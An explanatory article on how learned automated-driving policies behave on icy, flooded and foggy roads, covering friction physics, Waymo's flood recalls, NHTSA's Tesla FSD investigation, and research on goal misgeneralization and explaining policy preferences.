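# How learned driving policies behave on bad roads, and how far that behaviour can be understood and predicted

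## What is a learned driving policy, and what does a bad road change?

The driving policy is the part of an automated car's software that chooses how the car moves. It is a function that takes what the car observes through cameras, radar and other sensors, and outputs either a planned path or steering, throttle and brake commands. For more than two decades, engineers wrote most of this function by hand, as rules and cost formulas. In a learned policy, the function is a neural network, and its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted on recorded or simulated driving. Nobody writes a rule for slush, but the network still produces an action there because it produces one for every input. The resulting manoeuvre (a recognisable stretch of driving, such as braking in lane or swerving) may or may not suit the surface.

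Bad roads are common enough to matter. Neumeister and Pape (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather*, cite US federal statistics that weather plays a part in more than one in five motor vehicle crashes. Most automated features on sale when they wrote were not designed for the full range of bad weather.

### Policy, planner and controller

At each moment a policy receives an observation and returns an action. For example, in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026) trained a network to keep a simulated car on a given path while the surface switched between asphalt and ice. The observation, which the network receives ten times a second, consists of the car's forward and sideways velocity, its yaw rate (how fast it is rotating about its vertical axis), its dimensions, and the next ten points of the path. The action is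 a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for throttle or brake and one for steering.

This network is a low-level controller, meaning that it follows a path that another component, the planner, has chosen. The planner might output "move half a lane left and drop to 8 m/s over the next four seconds", and the controller works out the pedal and steering commands to do this. As Gu and colleagues point out, every automated car needs a controller, whether its planner is a set of rules or a large neural network, and a perfect plan doesn't help if the controller loses control of the car when asphalt turns to ice.

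On a slippery road, planning errors are hard to tell from control errors by watching the car. If it slides over the lane line, the planner may have chosen a path that needed more grip than the road had, or the controller may have failed to follow a feasible path.

### Separate modules or one network

Older systems divided the work among modules. One program detected pedestrians, another tracked cars, another handled traffic lights, and a planner used their outputs. The robotaxi company Waymo gives a similar list in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) and complains of "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. An end-to-end system replaces the modules and planner with a single network, trained as a whole to turn sensor input into driving output.

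Tesla builds its system this way. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), a conference talk by the company's vice-president of AI, describes one network that takes in video from seven or eight cameras, the route and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration. Engineers can prompt the network for a list of objects or road edges when debugging, but the car does not need that list to drive.

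Two of his reasons bear directly on bad roads. He called the interface between perception and planning lossy. A hypothetical perception module that outputs only vehicles and lane lines, for example, would omit that the asphalt ahead looks glazed. He also said that trade-offs are hard to write as code, and showed a Tesla on a two-way road moving into the empty oncoming lane to get round a puddle. A hand-written planner would need one number for the nuisance of driving through water and another for the risk of driving on the wrong side of the road, and the right numbers change with every scene. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which he calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and argues that a network learns the human answer from human data. That is plausible for puddles that many drivers have driven round. But the company selected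 the clip, and it doesn't show how the network would handle the same trade-off when the water is deep or the oncoming lane is only partly in view.

Waymo objects to letting such a network drive without a check, on the ground that engineers cannot easily work out how a pure end-to-end system arrives at a decision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice-president of onboard software, adds that even the best models "still hallucinate" and that a car on the road has no refresh button. (Waymo and Tesla are competitors, and each account is also an advertisement.)

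Waymo's cars depend on learned networks at nearly every stage, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One network fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data over time. Another, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets camera images of rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. Both feed a decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate validation layer then checks each trajectory. In a 2026 description, Waymo says this layer checks trajectories against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and lists reinforcement learning among its techniques, so it is more than a short table of hand-written limits.

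The two designs may be closer than the companies' rhetoric implies. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* makes this case and cites EMMA, a Waymo research prototype that mapped raw camera data straight to trajectories but was poor at spatial reasoning and needed too much computing for commercial use. In both fleets, then, a learned network generates the planned motion, though in Waymo's cars another component can reject it. Neither of the two Waymo posts gives the rejection rate or describes what the car does after a rejection.

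### Two ways of training

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. The data are pairs: an observation o from the car's sensors, and the action a that the human driver took. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ so that its output π_θ(o) comes close to a, by making the average of some error measure

loss(π_θ(o), a)

as small as possible over all the recorded pairs. No term in that average refers to grip or to crashing. An icy road contributes only as often as icy roads occur in the recordings, and it contributes whatever the driver happened to do there. Developers therefore work hard on which recordings they keep. Elluswamy described triggers in customers' cars that catch rare scenes during manual driving, out of a fleet that produces, by Teslarati's report of his post, the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. Waymo relied heavily on manual driving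 in the past and now has far more mileage from cars with nobody at the wheel. A network can match recordings closely and still drive badly, as Elluswamy conceded, because errors on the road change what the car meets next.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no driver to copy. The policy drives in a simulator, a reward function scores each moment, and training raises the expected value of the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

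where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number at or just below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. In the study by Gu and colleagues the reward is progress along the path, shrunk by penalties for drifting off it, for wrong heading or speed and for jerky control, with a fixed deduction if the car crashes or leaves the road. Braking and swerving do not appear in the formula by name. The network ends up with whatever mixture scored well in simulation. Waymo trains its driver with rewards and penalties in simulation too, using a separate model, the Critic, to judge the driving, and Elluswamy named the same kind of training as a use for Tesla's simulator. A policy in a real car may thus owe some habits to human drivers and others to a score.

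### Less grip

Bad weather can reduce tyre grip, limit what the sensors detect, and hide the depth or extent of a hazard. These effects often occur together, but they are separate. Fog reduces visibility with little effect on grip, for example, and black ice can reduce grip even on a clear night.

Grip has the cleanest mathematics. A car can turn or slow down only by pushing on the road through its tyres, and the friction coefficient μ is the ratio of the largest force a tyre can exert along the road to the load it carries. Braking and steering share that force:

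√(Fx² + Fy²) ≤ μFz

Here Fx is the force along the car (braking or driving), Fy is the force across it, and Fz is the load pressing the tyre onto the road. This limit is called the friction circle because the available combinations of Fx and Fy fill a circle of radius μFz. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, describe it as "one limited force budget". A tyre that uses 80% of its available force for braking has 60% left for steering, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. At 95% braking it has 31% left, and at full braking it has none.

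The braking distance follows. If all the available force on level ground goes into stopping, that force is μmg for a car of mass m, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The mass cancels, the deceleration is μg, and a car at speed v stops in

d = v²/(2μg)

At 15 m/s (54 km/h) this gives the distances in the second column below. The values of μ are illustrative, roughly those of dry asphalt, snow and ice. The distances leave out reaction time, which adds 15 m for every second of delay.

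| μ | Braking distance from 15 m/s | Road used to shift 2 m sideways at 15 m/s | Highest speed on a bend of 50 m radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 m | 15 m | 20 m/s |
| 0.3 | 38 m | 25 m | 12 m/s |
| 0.1 | 115 m | 43 m | 7 m/s |

The other two columns apply the same limit to steering. A car that accelerates sideways as hard as it can for half the time, then equally hard in the opposite direction for the other half, shifts sideways by a distance y in a time of 2√(y/(μg)). A car taking a bend of radius R at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R, which cannot exceed μg, so its top speed is √(μgR).

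Braking distance grows in proportion to 1/μ, but the distance needed to sidestep grows only in proportion to 1/√μ, so losing grip changes which manoeuvre needs less road. On the dry surface braking is very slightly shorter, while on ice the sidestep takes well under half the braking distance. Chandra Shekar and colleagues start from a related observation, that past a certain closing speed and distance no braking can prevent an impact, but a violent steering manoeuvre still might.

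The sidestep figures are too idealised to conclude that cars should swerve on ice. They treat the car as a point that can push sideways instantly, assume that the road alongside is empty, and leave no margin for a wrong estimate of μ. A car that overestimates its grip may slide into another lane if it swerves, whereas it would mostly keep sliding down its own lane if it braked in a straight line.

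### Grip has to be inferred

A car's software normally estimates μ from how the surface looks and how the car responds, rather than measuring it in advance. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes a system that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road. The system also uses what the car "sees (and feels)" and what it can infer from other road users, and it adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. Each car shares its readings with the rest of the fleet in the city. The post gives no error rates.

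A car's motion reveals little about grip during gentle driving. Braking at 1 m/s² needs a μ of only about 0.1, so a car braking that gently responds almost identically on dry asphalt and on snow. The difference becomes clear only when the car needs more force than the poorer surface can supply, which tends to happen in an emergency. Gu and colleagues built this difficulty into their study by giving their ordinary controllers no label for the surface. These controllers have to rely on quantities such as sideways velocity, which shows a slide once it has begun. For comparison, they trained "oracle" versions that receive the true label, asphalt or ice, as part of the observation.

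A car is travelling at 15 m/s on a damp-looking road, with an obstacle 40 m ahead. If the friction coefficient μ is 0.3, full braking stops the car with about 2 m to spare. If a film of ice lowers μ to 0.1, the car is still moving at 12 m/s when it reaches the obstacle, even under full braking. If the camera images match and the car has not yet tested the surface, the policy receives the same observation in both cases, so it produces the same action, or the same action probabilities if it chooses at random. More training cannot fix this, because the input does not show which surface the car is on. A policy can slow down early enough for the worse surface, but it would then drive very slowly on every damp road. It can brake lightly beforehand to test the surface, though only firm enough braking will distinguish snow from asphalt. Or the car can get information from elsewhere, such as the air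 temperature or another vehicle that has just skidded there.

### Poorer sensing, and water of unknown depth

Rain, fog, snow and dirt degrade some sensors more than others. Waymo says that radar works through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure cameras, and that its detailed maps also help when visibility is poor. Response.jp's *グーグル「ウェイモ」、第6世代自動運転システムで完全自律走行を開始* (2026), a Japanese report on Waymo's newest hardware, repeats the company's claims that ordinary car cameras can struggle with raindrops, road grime and ice, and that its own cars wash their cameras and fall back on lidar and radar. Tesla's system uses only cameras, according to the profile published with Elluswamy's talk.

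The older test evidence is at least independent of the manufacturers. Neumeister and Pape report closed-course trials of cars that had driver-assistance features and a human in charge. The testers sprayed water, drove on snow, packed snow onto sensors and put salt brine on the windscreen in front of the camera. Performance varied a great deal between vehicles. Those systems are at least seven years old, so the results are little guide to how well a current car copes, but the variation is a reason not to assume that one kind of weather makes every system respond the same way.

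A degraded image is dangerous for a learned policy because it can resemble an image of a safe road. If fog hides a stopped lorry, the closest match in the training data may be an image of an empty road. To be safe, the policy must respond to the fog itself by limiting its speed so that it can stop within the visible distance. With 30 m of visibility, and again no allowance for reaction time, the braking formula gives a maximum speed of about 22 m/s at μ = 0.8 and under 8 m/s at μ = 0.1.

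Floodwater poses a different problem because its surface can be clearly visible while its depth and the road underneath are hidden. Water five centimetres deep can look much like water fifty centimetres deep, and either may cover a missing piece of road. Slowing down helps on ice, as stopping distance falls with the square of speed, but it does not change how deep the water is. The useful clues to depth are indirect: how much of the kerb is showing, how far up the wheels of the car in front the water comes, and whether the road dips. The choice is then mostly between going in and staying out, and wrongly going in can do far more harm than wrongly staying out. Elluswamy's puddle was an easier case because there was a dry way round it, and he did not discuss water that covers the whole road. Snow over a ditch, or a patch of ice of unknown length, raises the same difficulty.

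### Conditions outside the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets. It takes two forms on bad roads. Fog changes the observations, so the network receives images unlike those it was trained on. Ice can change what an action does without changing the observation, so the same brake command, given the same image, produces a longer slide.

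Chandra Shekar and colleagues tested a learned controller for the J-turn, a stunt in which a reversing car spins through 180°. Its developers had tuned it on dry asphalt from one starting state and reported 90.11% success there. The new tests used the CARLA driving simulator and covered 1,152 combinations of conditions, with the friction coefficient μ ranging from 0.9 in clear weather to 0.6 in rain. The controller passed only 16.9% of these trials.

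That figure does not show what rain alone does, because weather was only one of six factors in the grid. Two of the others were the controller's own switching thresholds, so a large share of the trials ran a deliberately mistimed version of the learned behaviour. The new pass mark was also stricter, although that accounts for only 20 of the failures. The experiment does show that a score of 90% under the training conditions was a very poor guide to the score outside them. In all the failed trials, the software ran without a fault and behaved as training had shaped it to.

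The same grid shows where edge cases come from. An edge case is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary factors, that training and testing covered thinly or not at all. Six factors with at most four settings each already gave 1,152 combinations, and a real road has many more factors. A bend, a shaded patch, an overnight frost and a cyclist are each ordinary, but the combination may be rare. A larger fleet also meets rare events more often. Waymo says its cars, which cover millions of miles a week, deal with one-in-a-million events every week, and that finding every edge case on the road is impossible.

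Developers can also keep their cars off the road in some conditions. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is approved to drive. Waymo says that it expands its service with clear guidelines about when its cars will operate, based on local conditions. This only works if a person or component can tell whether a street is inside the domain at a given moment, and the weather can change during a trip. Neumeister and Pape found in 2019 that it was unclear whose job this was, and listed metrics for defining the domain among the research still to do. The friction circle suggests why such metrics are hard to write. A domain that admits "light snow" sets a limit on the weather, but the car's stopping distance depends on μ, which on a street with a light dusting can be 0.3 along most of its length and 0.1 at the junction.

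## What have driverless cars done on flooded, snowy and foggy roads?

On flooded roads, some of Waymo's driverless cars have driven into water that was too deep for them, and others have stopped in front of water and blocked the street. On snow, the public evidence comes almost entirely from test drives with a human in the driver's seat. For fog, glare and dust, the main source is a US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software, which needs a human driver to supervise it. These records show what the cars did, but not whether a learned planner, a perception model or a written rule produced the behaviour.

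### San Antonio and recall 26E026

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Its software detected water that might be impassable, but the car continued at reduced speed. This is Waymo's own account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which published it as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The report does not cover what happened next. According to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026), which draws on the San Antonio Express-News, floodwater from Salado Creek swept the car away and crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water elsewhere in San Antonio on 4 April.

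Waymo said the defect occurs on higher-speed roads, where a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The recall covered all 3,791 Waymo vehicles capable of driving without a human, and the company estimated that all of them had the defect. Waymo restricted the fleet on the day of the flood, before its safety board decided on the recall on 24 April.

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding is more likely. The form lists no change to what a car does once it has reached the water. Press accounts of a software update that addressed the problem, such as Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), overstate the remedy.

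The field for the cause of the defect is blank in the public version of Waymo's form. "Slow but not stop" could describe several different faults. The perception model may have given deep water too low a probability. A learned planner may have copied human drivers, who slow down and roll through most puddles. An engineer may have written a rule to slow for possible floodwater but no rule to stop for it. Or the car may have recognised the water too late. At 40 mph, with an illustrative friction coefficient (μ) of 0.5 for wet asphalt, the braking distance is about 33 m, so a car that first detected the water from 15 m away would still enter it at 13 m/s under full braking. Waymo has not published the detection distance. SFist, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, described the cars as designed to slow but not necessarily stop. That would suggest a deliberate rule, but nothing in the form supports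 the word "designed".

Waymo had no permanent fix to report when it filed its recall report. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company that its report did not describe the remedy and that it had to file an amended one. In a press statement, quoted in full in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026), Waymo promised "additional software safeguards" without describing them. As of the end of November 2026, no amended report with a final remedy appears to be public.

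Waymo has disclosed more about its fix for freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, lists software that recognises the zones better, gives them a more suitable priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo therefore changed both recognition and the ranking of hazards, but the description does not show whether engineers retrained a network or edited a rule. Problems on freeways continued. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that Waymo had recalled its whole driverless fleet, by then 4,488 vehicles, after cars entered closed freeway lanes.

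### Atlanta: flooding before the warning

The interim remedy failed within a month. On 20 May an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in Atlanta during heavy rain and sat there for about an hour before the company recovered it, Quartz (2026) reported. Waymo said the rain had flooded roads before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. The company uses these notices, among other signals, to prepare its fleet.

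If that explanation is right, it shows a weakness in relying on weather controls. Restrictions based on forecasts and alerts keep a car away from water only if the alert comes before the road floods. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how the car responds at the water's edge, and Waymo had announced no change to that response.

On the same day, another Waymo in Atlanta drove Rachael Knudsen, a journalist at the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, through flooded roads several times and then left her stranded, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Videos also showed a Waymo stalled on the city's North Avenue with water near its headlights.

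Waymo then suspended rides in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) attributes all six suspensions to cars that had driven on flooded roads, but the reasons varied. In Dallas and Houston, the company acted ahead of forecast storms, according to Quartz. Earlier in May, Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026) reported that the company had not yet resumed public rides in San Antonio after the April flood. The number of suspended cities is therefore a poor measure of how often cars entered water.

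### San Francisco: stopping in front of water

Six months later, most complaints were about cars that would not move. On 18 November 2026, a storm dropped 58.7 mm of rain on downtown San Francisco, close to the city's average for the whole month. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that figure and the mayor's count of at least five Waymos immobilised on flooded streets. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and already reduced the number of cars on the road. It stopped the service at around 11 a.m. and resumed it the next day.

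One car stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes, blocking one of the few passable lanes. Other drivers "had to veer into deeper water" to get round it, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report excerpted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). On Fell Street, a car stopped at a flooded junction with a passenger inside, and three support specialists took half an hour to move it remotely into the right-hand lane.

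A passenger crossing the city said that his Waymo, rather than freezing, had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half as it met one flooded street after another. His video shows it stopped in front of a puddle. It sounds as though the car could recognise water and pull out of the traffic, but could not find a dry route.

"Stalled" is also ambiguous in these reports, since it can mean either that the software held a working car still or that water had disabled the car. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one vehicle, on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard, as "disabled". The mayor's five may therefore include some cars that stopped too readily and others that stopped too late.

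Pausing service prevents both kinds of mistake, but it leaves passengers without the taxis. Waymo paused its Bay Area service before the next storm, at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, because of forecast rain and coastal flooding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The company had also suspended rides there on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning, according to Futurism's *Christmas Break*.

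### Did fixing one mistake cause the other?

A simple model shows why a developer might trade one of these mistakes for the other. Suppose that a car's observations give a probability p that the water ahead is impassable. Driving in does harm H if the water is impassable and no harm if it isn't. Stopping does harm S if the water was passable after all, because the car blocks the road for nothing. Stopping is then the better choice when

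pH > (1 − p)S, which is the same as p > S/(S + H)

If driving into deep water is 49 times as bad as a needless stop, a car should stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds 2%. A car that followed this rule would stop for water that had a 97% chance of being harmless, so nearly all such stops would be needless. Raising the threshold would leave fewer cars stopped in the street but send more into deep water. Better depth estimates would reduce both mistakes, because the estimated chance would usually be close to 0 or 100%.

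The model leaves out a lot, including the risk of stopping while water rises around the car and the fact that the car can sometimes turn back. Speed also matters, since a car that stops in a 40 mph lane is more likely to be hit from behind than one that stops on a side street. A larger S raises the threshold, which would fit a defect confined to higher-speed roads. But Waymo has not given this as the reason, and nobody outside the company knows whether its software contains such a threshold.

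Two news outlets have offered conjectures about why the cars behaved this way, but neither cites a statement from Waymo or a comparison between software versions. In May, SFist called the drive into the San Antonio flood "likely an over-compensation" for earlier cars that had stopped in traffic over small puddles, and pointed to a video on Reddit. After the November storm, TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026) suggested that Waymo seemed to have chosen to make its cars stop when in doubt. Together, these explanations would mean that Waymo overcorrected twice, first making its cars too likely to keep driving and then too likely to stop.

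There are also reasons to doubt it. Knudsen's car in Atlanta drove through floodwater several times and then stranded her, so the software in use in May could produce both outcomes on one trip. The San Francisco stops happened on city streets, whereas the recall concerned faster roads, so the two sets of incidents may involve different behaviour. A fair test would compare how the old and new software respond to the same floodwater, and only Waymo can run it.

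The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 shows that watching a driverless car may not reveal why it stopped. Waymos stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark, and some 1,600 cars stalled. According to the Chronicle, as quoted by Slashdot, the cars required a "confirmation check" from a human operator before they crossed, and hundreds of requests overwhelmed the operators. The bottleneck was therefore the procedure and the number of people available to carry it out, though an onlooker could easily have blamed a learned policy for being too timid. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said it was updating the fleet with specific information about power cuts so that cars could proceed more decisively. A similar bottleneck may have lengthened the stops in the November flood, given how long the remote recovery on Fell Street took, but Waymo has not said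 so.

### Snow

Driverless cars have had far fewer public incidents in snow, largely because they have carried few passengers in it. In its October 2025 post on all-weather driving, Waymo reported driving tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. Its engineers also made cars lose traction on ice at closed test sites and ran winter scenes in simulation year-round.

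Waymo called the way its cars adjust their speed and braking to snow, slush and ice "consistent and thoroughly tested", but it published no stopping distances or counts of slides that would let an outsider check. Its tens of thousands of snowy miles are also at most a thousandth of the more than 100 million fully autonomous miles it reported in the same post.

The following winter, Waymo tested its cars in more places. Fish (2026) reported in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* that Denver's winter was warm and dry, and that the cars there still had humans in the driver's seat. Waymo said it had found the conditions Denver lacked in other cities, including lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast. In March it released footage from six locations. Hunt (2026) noted in *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate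 in heavy snowfall* that the Philadelphia clip showed a freshly ploughed street with a light dusting of snow, while conditions in New York, Denver and Detroit looked harder. Waymo was also working on the problem of snowbanks blocking passengers' doors.

Footage that a company selects can show that its car is able to drive on a snowy street, but not how often the car fails there. If the human driver in a test takes over early, there is no record of what the software would have done next. A count of these takeovers for each type of road surface would be informative, but Waymo's winter statements do not include one.

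Waymo began offering public rides across 60 square miles of Denver in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver* and the Los Angeles Times. In late November the Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter driving conditions. The winter of 2026–27 is therefore the first in which Denver's passengers could ride through snow in a driverless car. Waymo may pause the service when it snows, as it now does for floods, in which case the winter will provide little evidence about how the cars handle ice.

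### Tesla in fog, glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA began to investigate its crashes in poor visibility in October 2024, after four reports. On 18 March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). A second summary with the same title, which opened the engineering analysis, covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists six more incidents to analyse.

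The alleged defect is limited to FSD's degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system missed common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

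Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. NHTSA also believes that the count of nine could be too low, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently. Without a reliable count, or the number of miles that FSD has driven in fog, nobody can calculate a crash rate.

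On 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the missing information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It requested monthly mileage by driving mode, the distances at which the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and details of any braking or steering the car does while handing over control. It asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla had used to train two versions of its visibility failsafe, and what cut-off triggers each version. NHTSA also asked about a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

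In one request, NHTSA asked about every update Tesla had made since April 2023 to reduce false detections, and the needless braking they cause, in poor visibility. It wanted to know whether each update had also made the system miss more real hazards. The trade-off is the same as with floodwater. Tuning the system to ignore harmless glare may prevent hard braking that could get the car hit from behind, but it may also make the system miss a lorry hidden in the glare.

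Tesla's answers were due by 12 August. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis, and it doesn't appear to have led to a recall since.

A finding against Tesla might still not explain how the cars drove, because the alleged defect concerns detecting poor visibility and warning the driver. A late warning explains why a human did not brake in time, but not why the software failed to slow the car enough by itself. The driving network may have treated a washed-out image as an empty road, or lost a vehicle it had detected a moment earlier. The logs, video and planned paths that NHTSA requested for each crash could help show which of these happened.

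## What does it mean to say that a policy prefers a manoeuvre?

Waymo told NHTSA that its cars "may slow but not stop" for deep water. Saying that the cars preferred slowing to stopping can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the reward function scores one outcome above another, that the policy contains an estimate favouring one action, or that the policy tends to take that action.

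### Reward, value and tendency

If a reward formula deducts 100 points for a crash and 1 for a late arrival, it ranks arriving late above crashing, even before training starts. That ranking doesn't determine whether the trained policy will steer or brake to avoid the crash.

Many RL methods learn an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the total future reward that will follow if the car takes action a in situation s. If Q(s, brake) is 12 and Q(s, steer) is 9, braking has the higher estimated reward, by 3. Training produces this value ranking, and the estimates behind it can be wrong, especially on surfaces that training seldom included.

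A tendency is a fact about what a policy does. Researchers write π(a | o) for the probability that policy π takes action a when it receives observation o. Every policy has tendencies, but a policy that learned only by imitation has no reward function and normally no value estimate, so saying that it prefers braking can only mean that it usually brakes.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents whose reward, value estimates and actions favoured three different things. The agents were trained on a video game called CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still ran skilfully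 to the end of the level and mostly ignored the coin. These agents have an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates future reward, and the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic gave high value to reaching the wall, while the actor just moved right. Nobody watching the training levels could have told whether an agent was aiming for the coin, aiming for the wall or just moving right.

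A driving policy could learn a similar substitute. If every icy road in training also had snow on the verges, slowing for ice and slowing for white verges would earn the same reward. Black ice on a clear night, with no snow on the verges, would then be the first test of which one the policy had learned.

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is encouraging, but a result from a simple game doesn't tell us how many odd icy roads a driving policy needs in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents in grid worlds still learned the wrong goal under domain randomization, a standard method that varies the training levels and maximises average reward. An average gives little weight to the rare levels where the substitute goal fails. Methods that select levels with high regret (the gap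 between the best possible score and the policy's own) were more robust, though they did not always find the intended policy.

### Tracing one choice to one bad experience

Value rankings are easiest to study when the policy is a table instead of a neural network. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained such a policy to drive in the CARLA simulator, on a 232 m loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Every 0.2 seconds it picks one of nine combinations of steering (left, straight or right) and pedal (throttle, coast or brake). It always takes the action with the highest Q-value in its table, so its tendency always matches its value ranking.

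In one situation the driver chose left + brake over straight + throttle by a margin of 6.14. In training episode 435, straight + throttle in that same situation had taken the car off the road, which carries a penalty of 100. When the researchers replayed the training log without the record of that accident, straight + throttle came out ahead by 1.49. When they kept the record but deleted its penalty, left + brake stayed ahead, but by only 0.48. The preference therefore depended on one accident during training, and most of its margin came from the penalty.

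They repeated this for 47 decisions. In 46, removing a small group of bad experiences, or just their penalties, switched the driver to the specific alternative they had asked about, and in 25 a single experience was enough. The results are this clear in large part because each entry in the table is separate. In a neural network, every training record slightly changes numbers that the policy also uses in other situations. The replay also can't show what else the driver would have tried if it had never left the road.

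The 47 decisions came from 140 failed drives by versions of the driver trained without the bad experiences or their penalties. On the matching drives, the fully trained driver passed through the relevant situation only 38 times. Many of these preferences therefore existed in the table but did not affect where the car went.

### Behaviour as a number

An explanation of one decision may not explain a habit. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music recommender that plays the same song for 10% of requests. Each choice of the song may be reasonable, and only the repetition needs explaining. The paper also gives the example of a robotaxi system that brakes needlessly hard near cyclists, for which it cites Zoox's 2025 recall of 258 vehicles.

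BXRL stands for behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning. Its idea of behaviour comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who treated traits such as being a smoker as tendencies to do certain things in certain conditions. A behaviour in this sense consists of actions, recurs across many drives, comes in degrees, and has a limited scope, such as wet junctions or only the brake pedal. Rachum and colleagues then define a behaviour measure as any function m that takes a policy π and returns a single number, with larger numbers meaning more of the behaviour. Tailgating, for instance, could be

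m(π) = average of 1 − π(SLOWER | o) over observations o in which the car ahead is close

The set of observations stays fixed when the policy changes, so computing m doesn't require running the simulator. If the policy is a neural network, software can also calculate how a small change in each of the network's parameters would affect m. However, m doesn't measure the consequences of a manoeuvre. For example, a measure of braking has the same value whether the car stops or slides through the junction.

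People usually ask "why?" with an alternative in mind, and BXRL turns such contrastive questions into differences. "Why steer rather than brake?" becomes "why is π(steer | o) − π(brake | o) high?" A difference can also compare the same action in two scenes, as in π(brake | icy road) − π(brake | damp road). A difference of zero would mean that the policy does not react to the ice, but it would not show whether the sensors missed the ice or the network ignored it.

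### How the choice of scenes changes the answer

Let m be the average of P(steer) − P(brake) over a set of scenes with an obstacle ahead. In scenes of type A, the policy steers with probability 0.7 and brakes with probability 0.3, so each scores +0.4. In type B it steers with probability 0.2 and brakes with probability 0.8, so each scores −0.6. If a fraction p of the scenes are of type A,

m = 0.4p − 0.6(1 − p) = p − 0.6

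The same policy seems to prefer steering when 80% of the scenes are type A (m = +0.20) and braking when 40% are (m = −0.20). Both figures are correct, but they are averages over different roads, so a report that gives m is incomplete without the mix of scenes.

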